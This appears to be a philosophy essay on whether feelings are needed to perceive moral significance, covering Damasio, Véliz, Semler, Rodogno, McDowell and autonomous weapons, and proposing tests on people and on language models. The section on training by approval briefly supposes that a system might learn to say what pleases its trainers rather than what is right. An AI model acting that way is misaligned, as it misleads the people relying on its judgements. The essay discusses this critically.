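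The case of Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot suggests that someone can answer questions about what matters and still fail to notice it. Elliot lost part of his prefrontal cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. Damasio writes in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that Elliot did well on tests of moral and social reasoning, and could think of many ways to deal with an awkward situation. But after listing them he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Outside the laboratory he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. He seems to have seen every option without any of them standing out, but his mistakes were mostly imprudent rather than immoral.

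To test what people notice, researchers could show them short films without mentioning morality. One two-minute film might show a resident in the day room of a care home who keeps glancing at a glass he can't reach. A lamp flickers in the same shot, and pilot viewers have confirmed that it is as easy to see as the glass. The researchers first ask, "If you had just walked in, what would you do?" They then ask whether the viewer saw the glass. Finally, they tell her that the man can't reach it and ask whether she wants to change her first answer.

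Some viewers will move the glass without a prompt. Others will miss it but, once told about it, will immediately say they would move it. A third group will see the glass, or accept that it was there, and still not think it is relevant to what to do. Researchers can't tell the first two groups apart using stories that state the facts.

Researchers would need to test people whose emotions were reduced by a brain injury in adulthood, people injured in the same way as children, and people with injuries of similar size elsewhere in the brain. They could run the same test on autistic and non-autistic people with high and low alexithymia. Films in which a pan is about to boil over would show whether someone misses things in general, not only things that matter morally. Other films should show unfamiliar practices, so that viewers can't rely on a remembered rule. Some viewers should get a bonus for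 spotting what needs doing. If the bonus makes up for reduced emotion, then emotion was only directing attention, which the prospect of money can also do.

If people injured as adults noticed the glass as often as anyone and could still apply familiar rules, but didn't see anything wrong when a film showed an unfamiliar kind of neglect, that would be the best evidence so far for the constitutive claim. A reactive theorist could still say that the injury had destroyed an unemotional ability to recognise neglect, and that the feelings were missing as a result. To answer this, researchers would have to temporarily reduce healthy people's feelings without affecting anything else, and no known drug does that.

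## Could a system without feelings grasp ethical significance?

People with brain injuries or psychopathy still have some feelings. A machine might have none, which would make it a better test of whether moral perception needs affect. Suppose a care home has a camera in its day room, connected to a computer system that sends messages to the staff. One afternoon the system sends the message "The man by the window can't reach his water," though nobody had instructed it to look for glasses. Has it grasped that his thirst matters?

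Grasping the ethical significance of a man's thirst might mean detecting a fact that matters morally, treating that fact as a reason to act, understanding why thirst is bad for him, or being moved to help. A machine could do some of these without the others, and feelings may be necessary for only some of them.

Philosophers who write about this mostly ask whether moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness. Moral agency is roughly the ability to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what one does, and a creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. All affect is conscious in this sense, but a creature could be conscious without affect, for example if it saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant. So if moral agency doesn't require consciousness, it doesn't require affect either, but an argument that it requires consciousness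 might not show that it requires affect.

### Detecting what matters

The system can detect the man's glass, the brown curtains and his left shoe, but it has to pick out the glass as what matters.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that grasping ethical significance doesn't require consciousness. People often find out that someone is in pain by hearing him groan, but they can also learn it from a neighbour. A machine that knew that pain matters and which brain activity goes with it could identify cases of pain without feeling anything. Semler thinks it is important that an agent gets such information, but not how the agent gets it.

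This is convincing when somebody has already said what to look for, but it is less clear how a machine would pick out the glass if nobody had. People often notice such things through their feelings. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes David Shoemaker's view that an agent without feelings would find its options "flat and without salience". Damasio's patient Elliot, who could list his options but couldn't choose between them, seems to fit that description.

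But one thing can stand out from the rest without anybody feeling anything. A chess program, which presumably has no feelings, spends most of its time on a few promising moves. If a fact is salient whenever it influences what an agent does more than other facts do, then facts can be salient to machines. Someone who thinks that salience has to be felt will deny this, but should then say what the feeling adds, since the man gets his water with or without it.

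### Treating a fact as a reason

Semler distinguishes detecting a relevant fact from recognising it as a reason. In her example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that injures no one. He might see that the injury is a moral matter without counting it against the short way. Besides recognising the injury as a reason, he needs control over his decisions, so that he would decide differently if the facts were different.

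Véliz doesn't think that a machine can treat anything as a reason. Joan may have offered the woman on the subway her seat because the woman's arms ached. Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. In her view, the robot can't want to relieve aching arms, because it has no desires and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. She thinks it is only following an instruction when it offers to help.

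We could tell the difference by changing the situation. Suppose the woman says that her physiotherapist has told her to carry the bags herself. A robot with the instruction "if someone is struggling with bags, take them" will take them anyway. If the robot instead leaves the bags alone but stays close in case she stumbles, it is acting like someone who sees her discomfort as a reason to help. It might only have a longer list of instructions that covers physiotherapists, but that explanation becomes less believable as the robot copes with more unexpected changes.

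Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, because people can only programme it. She wrote this in 2021, and had in mind programs such as those that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges. Such a program can't wonder whether it is wrong to prey on poor people, or look for a better job. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, give different answers when users offer them reasons. They may also do so when users flatter them, so this doesn't show that they recognise good reasons as good. But it weakens the claim that reprogramming a machine is the only way to change what it does.

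### Does understanding cruelty require having been hurt?

Véliz's main argument is about understanding. She discusses moral zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but have no experiences. They give to charity and apologise when they step on someone's foot, but they have never felt pain, guilt or anything else. She thinks that they couldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in some respects. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

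1. A moral agent has to understand what it means to inflict pain.
2. Nobody can understand this without knowing from experience what pain is like.
3. A system without feelings has no such experience.
4. So a system without feelings can't be a moral agent.

She thinks a person without some experience of pleasure and pain couldn't know what he was doing to anybody. But she doesn't require him to have had every kind of pain. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he has been hurt in other ways.

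Semler rejects the second premise. Someone who has never felt pain could still understand most of what is covered by the concept of pain we apply to other people. She could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for her to know her obligations and how to fulfil them.

Semler also doubts that people understand others by extrapolating from their own experience. If Mel has only been sad in ordinary ways, a severely depressed friend may resent her saying she knows how he feels. Nobody can imagine what it is like to be an octopus in pain, yet people understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

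These examples show that there is more to understanding than having had similar experiences. They don't show that someone could understand suffering without having had any experiences, since Mel has at least been sad, and everyone who worries about octopuses has been hurt. Semler acknowledges this and calls her claim partly speculative, because no existing creature understands morality without being conscious. She thinks her opponents must now explain how a little experience of pain could help someone understand morality as a whole.

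Mary's case gives part of an answer. Before her burn, she could learn from other people *that* pain is bad, but perhaps couldn't understand *why*. Semler tests understanding with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what to say about similar cases. Before the burn, Mary could have done all this for the claim that it is wrong to slam a door on someone's fingers. She could have explained that it would hurt him, that he would hate it, and that he had done nothing to deserve it. She would have got stuck only if someone had asked what is so bad about being hurt. But people who have felt pain can't put much of an answer into words either.

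Véliz seems right that a system without feelings would lack some knowledge, but Semler also seems right that the system could do without it for many purposes. This knowledge probably isn't necessary for moral agency, because the system could still work out whom it mustn't hurt and explain why to almost anyone.

Véliz's argument also applies better to some wrongs than to others. A person may not need to have felt pain to understand what is wrong with counting one candidate's votes twice. Véliz could reply that unfairness matters only to creatures who can be hurt or pleased. But that is a claim about who can be wronged, and someone could accept it and still think that a machine could understand the unfairness.

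Even if all of Véliz's premises are true, they support the acquisition claim more than the constitutive one. A surgeon who had a kidney stone ten years ago has the experience Véliz requires, even if she feels nothing while treating her patient. Véliz does say that people flinch when they imagine hurting someone, and that these feelings help them decide what to do. But she names past experience, rather than the flinch, as what they need to understand pain.

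### Does "wrong" mean anything without guilt and anger?

Semler presents an argument by Raffaele Rodogno about the concept of wrongness. As a neo-sentimentalist, Rodogno explains moral concepts by the emotions that things merit. On this kind of view, to think it was wrong to mock a colleague's accent is, roughly, to think that the mockers should feel guilty and that others may fairly be angry with them. Using the concept correctly therefore requires knowing when such emotions are called for, and Rodogno thinks only someone who has them can master this. He limits his conclusion to present-day robots and allows that later ones might be different.

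Rodogno compares wrongness with redness. In his example, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She can sort red socks from blue ones and say that blood is red. But she won't grasp why a red room feels different from a blue one, because colours affect people's moods through how they look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly miss some of what follows from an act's being wrong.

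Semler replies that it is too strict to say that the woman lacks the concept of red because she can't draw a few conclusions. She could also learn many of them, since people can tell her that blue rooms are calming, and she might guess that red suggests anger because of its connection with blood and fire. Semler also says we have no reason to rule out a machine that uses "morally wrong" correctly without being conscious, since a zombie that behaved exactly like a human being would use the phrase as human beings do.

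Semler's zombie doesn't help much, since Semler only imagines that it uses "wrong" correctly. Rodogno could reply that this is like imagining a blind woman who always guesses colours correctly, and that we would still want to know how she does it.

The comparison with colour may be more useful to Rodogno than Semler allows. The blind woman can do so well because her device measures something that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions. Nobody has a device for measuring cruelty. If McDowell is right that cruel acts have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise, any such device would have to learn from people's responses to those acts.

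However, knowing when anger is called for is different from being angry. A judge at an employment tribunal may calmly decide that a woman was right to be furious with her manager. The judge has presumably been angry before, so she isn't a counterexample to Rodogno. But she shows that someone can apply the concept without having the emotion at that moment, as the calm paramedic does at a crash. Rodogno's argument, like Véliz's, gives a role to the capacity for feeling, or to past feelings, but leaves open whether feeling is part of recognising any particular wrong.

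### Rules, examples and killer robots

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) argue against autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to kill without a human being's direction. Most objections to these weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor aim. Purves and colleagues want an objection that would still apply to a perfect weapon. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, summarises one of their arguments:

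1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement isn't codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons can't exercise moral judgement.

They base the second premise partly on McDowell's view that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. They don't say what moral judgement requires instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. They think a computer can't have any of these.

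The first premise assumes that programmers have to write down what a machine is supposed to do. Danaher objects that they can instead use machine learning, where they give the machine many examples and let it find the patterns. They still write rules for learning from the examples, but they don't write moral principles. He adds that engineers might one day copy how a human brain works, which wouldn't require anyone to list principles either. Semler argues that if the trouble is that nobody can write the rules, then it comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

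Purves and colleagues could reply that a machine that learns from examples still follows rules. It learns a huge set of numbers, and a computer uses them to calculate each answer mechanically. McDowell thinks nobody can safely apply a moral code that way.

But if uncodifiability counted against every mechanical process, it might count against people too. A kind woman's brain presumably obeys the laws of physics, and a complete description of it would be a huge set of numbers, as it would be for a trained system. That wouldn't make kindness codifiable in McDowell's sense, because nobody could read the description and learn what kindness requires. His claim is better understood as one about principles that someone could state and apply without sharing the virtuous person's outlook. The numbers in a trained system aren't principles of that kind. So although uncodifiability is a good objection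 to writing a moral rulebook for a machine, it is a poor objection to training the machine on examples.

Another of Véliz's worries does apply to training. She thinks programmers can give a machine only proxies, measurable things that usually go along with what matters. For example, they might tell it not to make people cry, but a nurse is right to vaccinate a baby even though the baby cries. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but they can't foresee every case. Training avoids the need to list exceptions. But if people train a system by approving or disapproving of its answers, their approval is another proxy. The system might learn to say what pleases them instead of what is right, and it could be hard to tell which it has learned until the two differ.

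### What a machine doesn't share with us

McDowell's remarks about the number series raise a harder problem for trained systems. A machine's training examples, like the start of a pupil's number series, are compatible with any number of ways of going on. McDowell thinks we can be confident that the pupil will go on as we would because she shares our responses. If a machine doesn't share them, we lack that reason to expect it to judge new cases as we would.

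One answer is that a system without feelings can learn indirectly from the feelings of people. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people have recorded what they found cruel, embarrassing or sad. A model might therefore become very good at predicting what people would call cruel without sharing their feelings.

A record of reactions doesn't by itself show which were right, but people also write about their mistakes. They explain that they laughed because they were nervous, or that they are ashamed of having found a joke funny. A system could learn to predict these second thoughts as well.

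This helps only where somebody has had second thoughts. Suppose everything ever written about care homes approves of tying confused residents to their chairs. An inspector who saw a woman pull at the straps might still realise that this is wrong. A system might too, since it has also read about prisoners, kidnappings and children who hate their car seats, and it could notice the resemblance. But whether the woman seems more like a prisoner or a child in a car seat depends on which similarities stand out. People may see her as more like a prisoner partly because they feel sorry for her, and we can't assume that a system without such feelings will find the same cases alike.

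McDowell's argument therefore gives us a reason to be less confident about how a machine will judge unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't prove that the machine will judge them wrongly. McDowell allows that some people can have enough affinity with our outlook to appreciate it from outside. His argument doesn't settle whether a creature that had learned about human feelings entirely by reading could do the same.

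### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also argue that soldiers should fight for the right reasons, an objection that would apply to machines even if they always made the right decision. Many people would be uneasy about sending a racist to fight in a just cause, even if he kept every rule of war, if he fought because he enjoyed killing people of another race. A machine wouldn't hate anyone, but Purves and colleagues say that it wouldn't have the right reasons either, because it can't act for reasons at all. They allow that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this objection.

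Danaher imagines a soldier who has good moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that can't act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. The people nearby seem unlikely to prefer the soldier. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, adds that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons. He thinks it is better to send a machine that can't act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one.

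These replies concern whether to use the weapons, and leave open whether a machine could act for a reason. Semler argues that it could, because people act on beliefs and desires, and neither has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and acts on that belief when she packs her passport, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she may feel no longing for it. If a machine believed that helping a stranger was right, and wanted to do what was right, it would be acting for a moral reason when it helped.

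Semler is probably right that many beliefs and desires have no feeling attached. It doesn't follow that something without any feelings could have beliefs and desires. Thea wants the marker because she wants to teach, and perhaps she wants to teach because she enjoys it or would be unhappy otherwise. Semler replies that even if she would eventually feel fulfilled, she doesn't feel that way when she wants the marker. That shows the feeling isn't part of this desire, but it might still be what makes Thea able to want anything.

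Purves and colleagues mention two accounts of taking something as a reason. On T. M. Scanlon's account, this means having something like a belief that the thing counts in favour of an act. On Mark Schroeder's, it involves a certain kind of salience, so that a person considering the act finds herself thinking about the reason. Purves and colleagues say that machines can do neither. On Schroeder's account, whether a machine can act for a reason depends on whether it can find things salient. So anyone who says that machines can't do this because they have no feelings is assuming that salience requires feeling, which is what the constitutive claim is supposed to establish.

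### Being moved without being touched

Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. She says that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that for a machine, values could only be items on a list, each with a number for its weight. A zombie that took its foot off someone's toes wouldn't have been moved by that person's pain.

Hume held that action requires a desire or passion as well as a belief. To reach her conclusion from this, Véliz also needs the claim that desires must be felt, which Semler denies. Semler adds that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If someone can help a stranger without expecting to feel better for it, good feelings aren't the only thing that can move a person. But this supports Semler less than she suggests, because someone who isn't trying to feel better may still be moved by a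 feeling such as pity.

McDowell's account of kindness helps her more, because it requires neither a further incentive nor a feeling at the time. If a machine reliably sent for help when someone was thirsty, without needing a reward, what would it lack?

A system without feelings might lack concern. A thermostat reliably turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but nobody thinks it cares about the people inside. Someone who cares about them will also notice a draught, find a blanket when the boiler breaks, and remember next winter that one of them feels the cold. A machine that did all this might be concerned for them, or it might only behave as if it were. The word "concern" is vague enough to allow either answer, and people who insist on the second are probably thinking of concern as something felt.

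*The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) argues that a machine's good behaviour wouldn't last. Stewart says people know that murder is wrong because of how it feels to think about it, and that these feelings come from a nervous system that took billions of years to evolve. A machine might act lovingly because it had calculated that this was useful, and stop when it calculated otherwise. Stewart gives little argument for his claim that only a biological nervous system could provide a more stable concern. Human feelings aren't very stable either. Huck Finn, for example, forgot his sympathy for Jim as soon as Tom Sawyer proposed an adventure. To find out whether a given machine's behaviour is more or less stable than that, people have to watch what it does.

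### How to test a language model

Stewart quotes the claim that a language model, compared with a typical person, is "inherently sociopathic". The comparison isn't very informative, because it is unclear what psychopaths fail to see. They also have selfish feelings, whereas a system without feelings wouldn't be greedy or frightened for itself. Semler suggests that such an agent might even have more desires about other people than about itself.

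A better test would check whether a model picks out what matters when nobody has asked a moral question. The films of the man and his glass were a way to test this in people. For a language model, researchers could use a week of shift notes from a care home. A nurse might write on three evenings that Mr Ellis's water glass was still full at bedtime, and the notes would mention a flickering lamp by the piano just as often. The researchers would ask the model to correct the spelling in one trial and to say what the next shift should know in another.

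If the model corrects the spelling without mentioning Mr Ellis, this shows little, since it has done what the researchers asked. Leaving him out is more worrying if the model tells the next shift about the lamp. The researchers could then point to the glass and see whether the model changes its advice. If it does, it had missed the fact or given it too little weight, but could treat it as a reason once someone mentioned it. They should also try an unfamiliar kind of neglect, though it would be hard to rule out that the model had read about something similar.

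A model that did well on these tests would have detected relevant facts and responded to them much as someone who saw them as reasons would. This wouldn't refute the constitutive claim unless the model had no affect, and its answers can't show that it has none. It learned to write from text by people who have feelings, so it might write about being worried for Mr Ellis whether or not it felt anything.

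Researchers can also look inside a model for a pattern of activity that appears when, for example, a text is about distress, and then strengthen or weaken that pattern to see how the model's answers change. Suppose weakening it made a model stop mentioning Mr Ellis but still correct spelling as well as before. The pattern would then do something like what concern does in people, according to the direction claim.

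A model's representation of distress still might not be a feeling. A model needs some way of representing distress just to continue a story about a distressed person, and a novelist can think about a character's terror while remaining calm. The experiments Hutton cites suggest that even in people, a reaction can affect behaviour without being felt.

Functionalists would say that any state with all the causes and effects of distress is distress. Philosophers who think zombies are possible would say that a zombie has such a state and feels nothing. Researchers can learn more about the causes and effects of a pattern in a model by strengthening and weakening it, but the two sides don't disagree about those. Such experiments could show that a model has nothing that plays the role of distress, and a functionalist would then conclude that it isn't distressed. If a model does have such a state,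 the experiments can't show which side is right about it.

### If it feels something, and if it doesn't

If the system in the day room has states that feel good or bad, it can't be a counterexample to the constitutive claim, however well it looks after the residents. It might even support the claim if it stopped seeing unfamiliar kinds of neglect as wrong whenever someone weakened those states. But such experiments would raise a moral problem, because a care home that increased the system's distress to make it more attentive would be making it suffer.

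If the system has states that function like emotions but don't feel like anything, a defender of the constitutive claim may want to count them as affect. That would change the claim to mean that perceiving what matters requires states with the right causes and effects. A reactive theorist or a believer in unemotional attention could accept much of this revised claim.

Suppose instead that the system has nothing like affect but still recognises unfamiliar kinds of neglect, responds sensibly when the facts change, and can explain itself. The defender would then have to say what the system misses. Véliz could say that it doesn't know what is bad about being thirsty, but a system with this shallower understanding of thirst could still have picked out the man's thirst as the fact that mattered. The defender might do better to say that affect is part of moral perception *in human beings*, just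 as feathers are part of how a bird flies although aeroplanes fly without them. This claim is more modest than the original, which was about what perceiving moral salience is.

If the system failed to grasp ethical significance, it would be hard to say whether its lack of feelings was the reason, because it also has no body, had no childhood, and has never had to live with people it has offended.

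Even if a system without feelings could grasp ethical significance, feelings would still matter in other ways. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines artificial agents that respond to moral reasons as competently as people do but have no felt emotions. She thinks we should still care whether a person or a machine makes a moral decision, even though we might not care which of two equally good doctors treats us. The machine's decisions needn't be worse, but some roles involve relationships or kinds of responsibility that require more than moral agency. The man by the window may get his water just as quickly from a system that feels nothing, and still have reason to want some of the people around him to be sorry that he was thirsty.

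It also would not follow that people could treat such a system however they liked. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that an agent could be autonomous, and deserve respect for its choices, even if nothing could be good or bad for it. If he is right, people might be able to wrong the system in the day room even if they could not hurt it.
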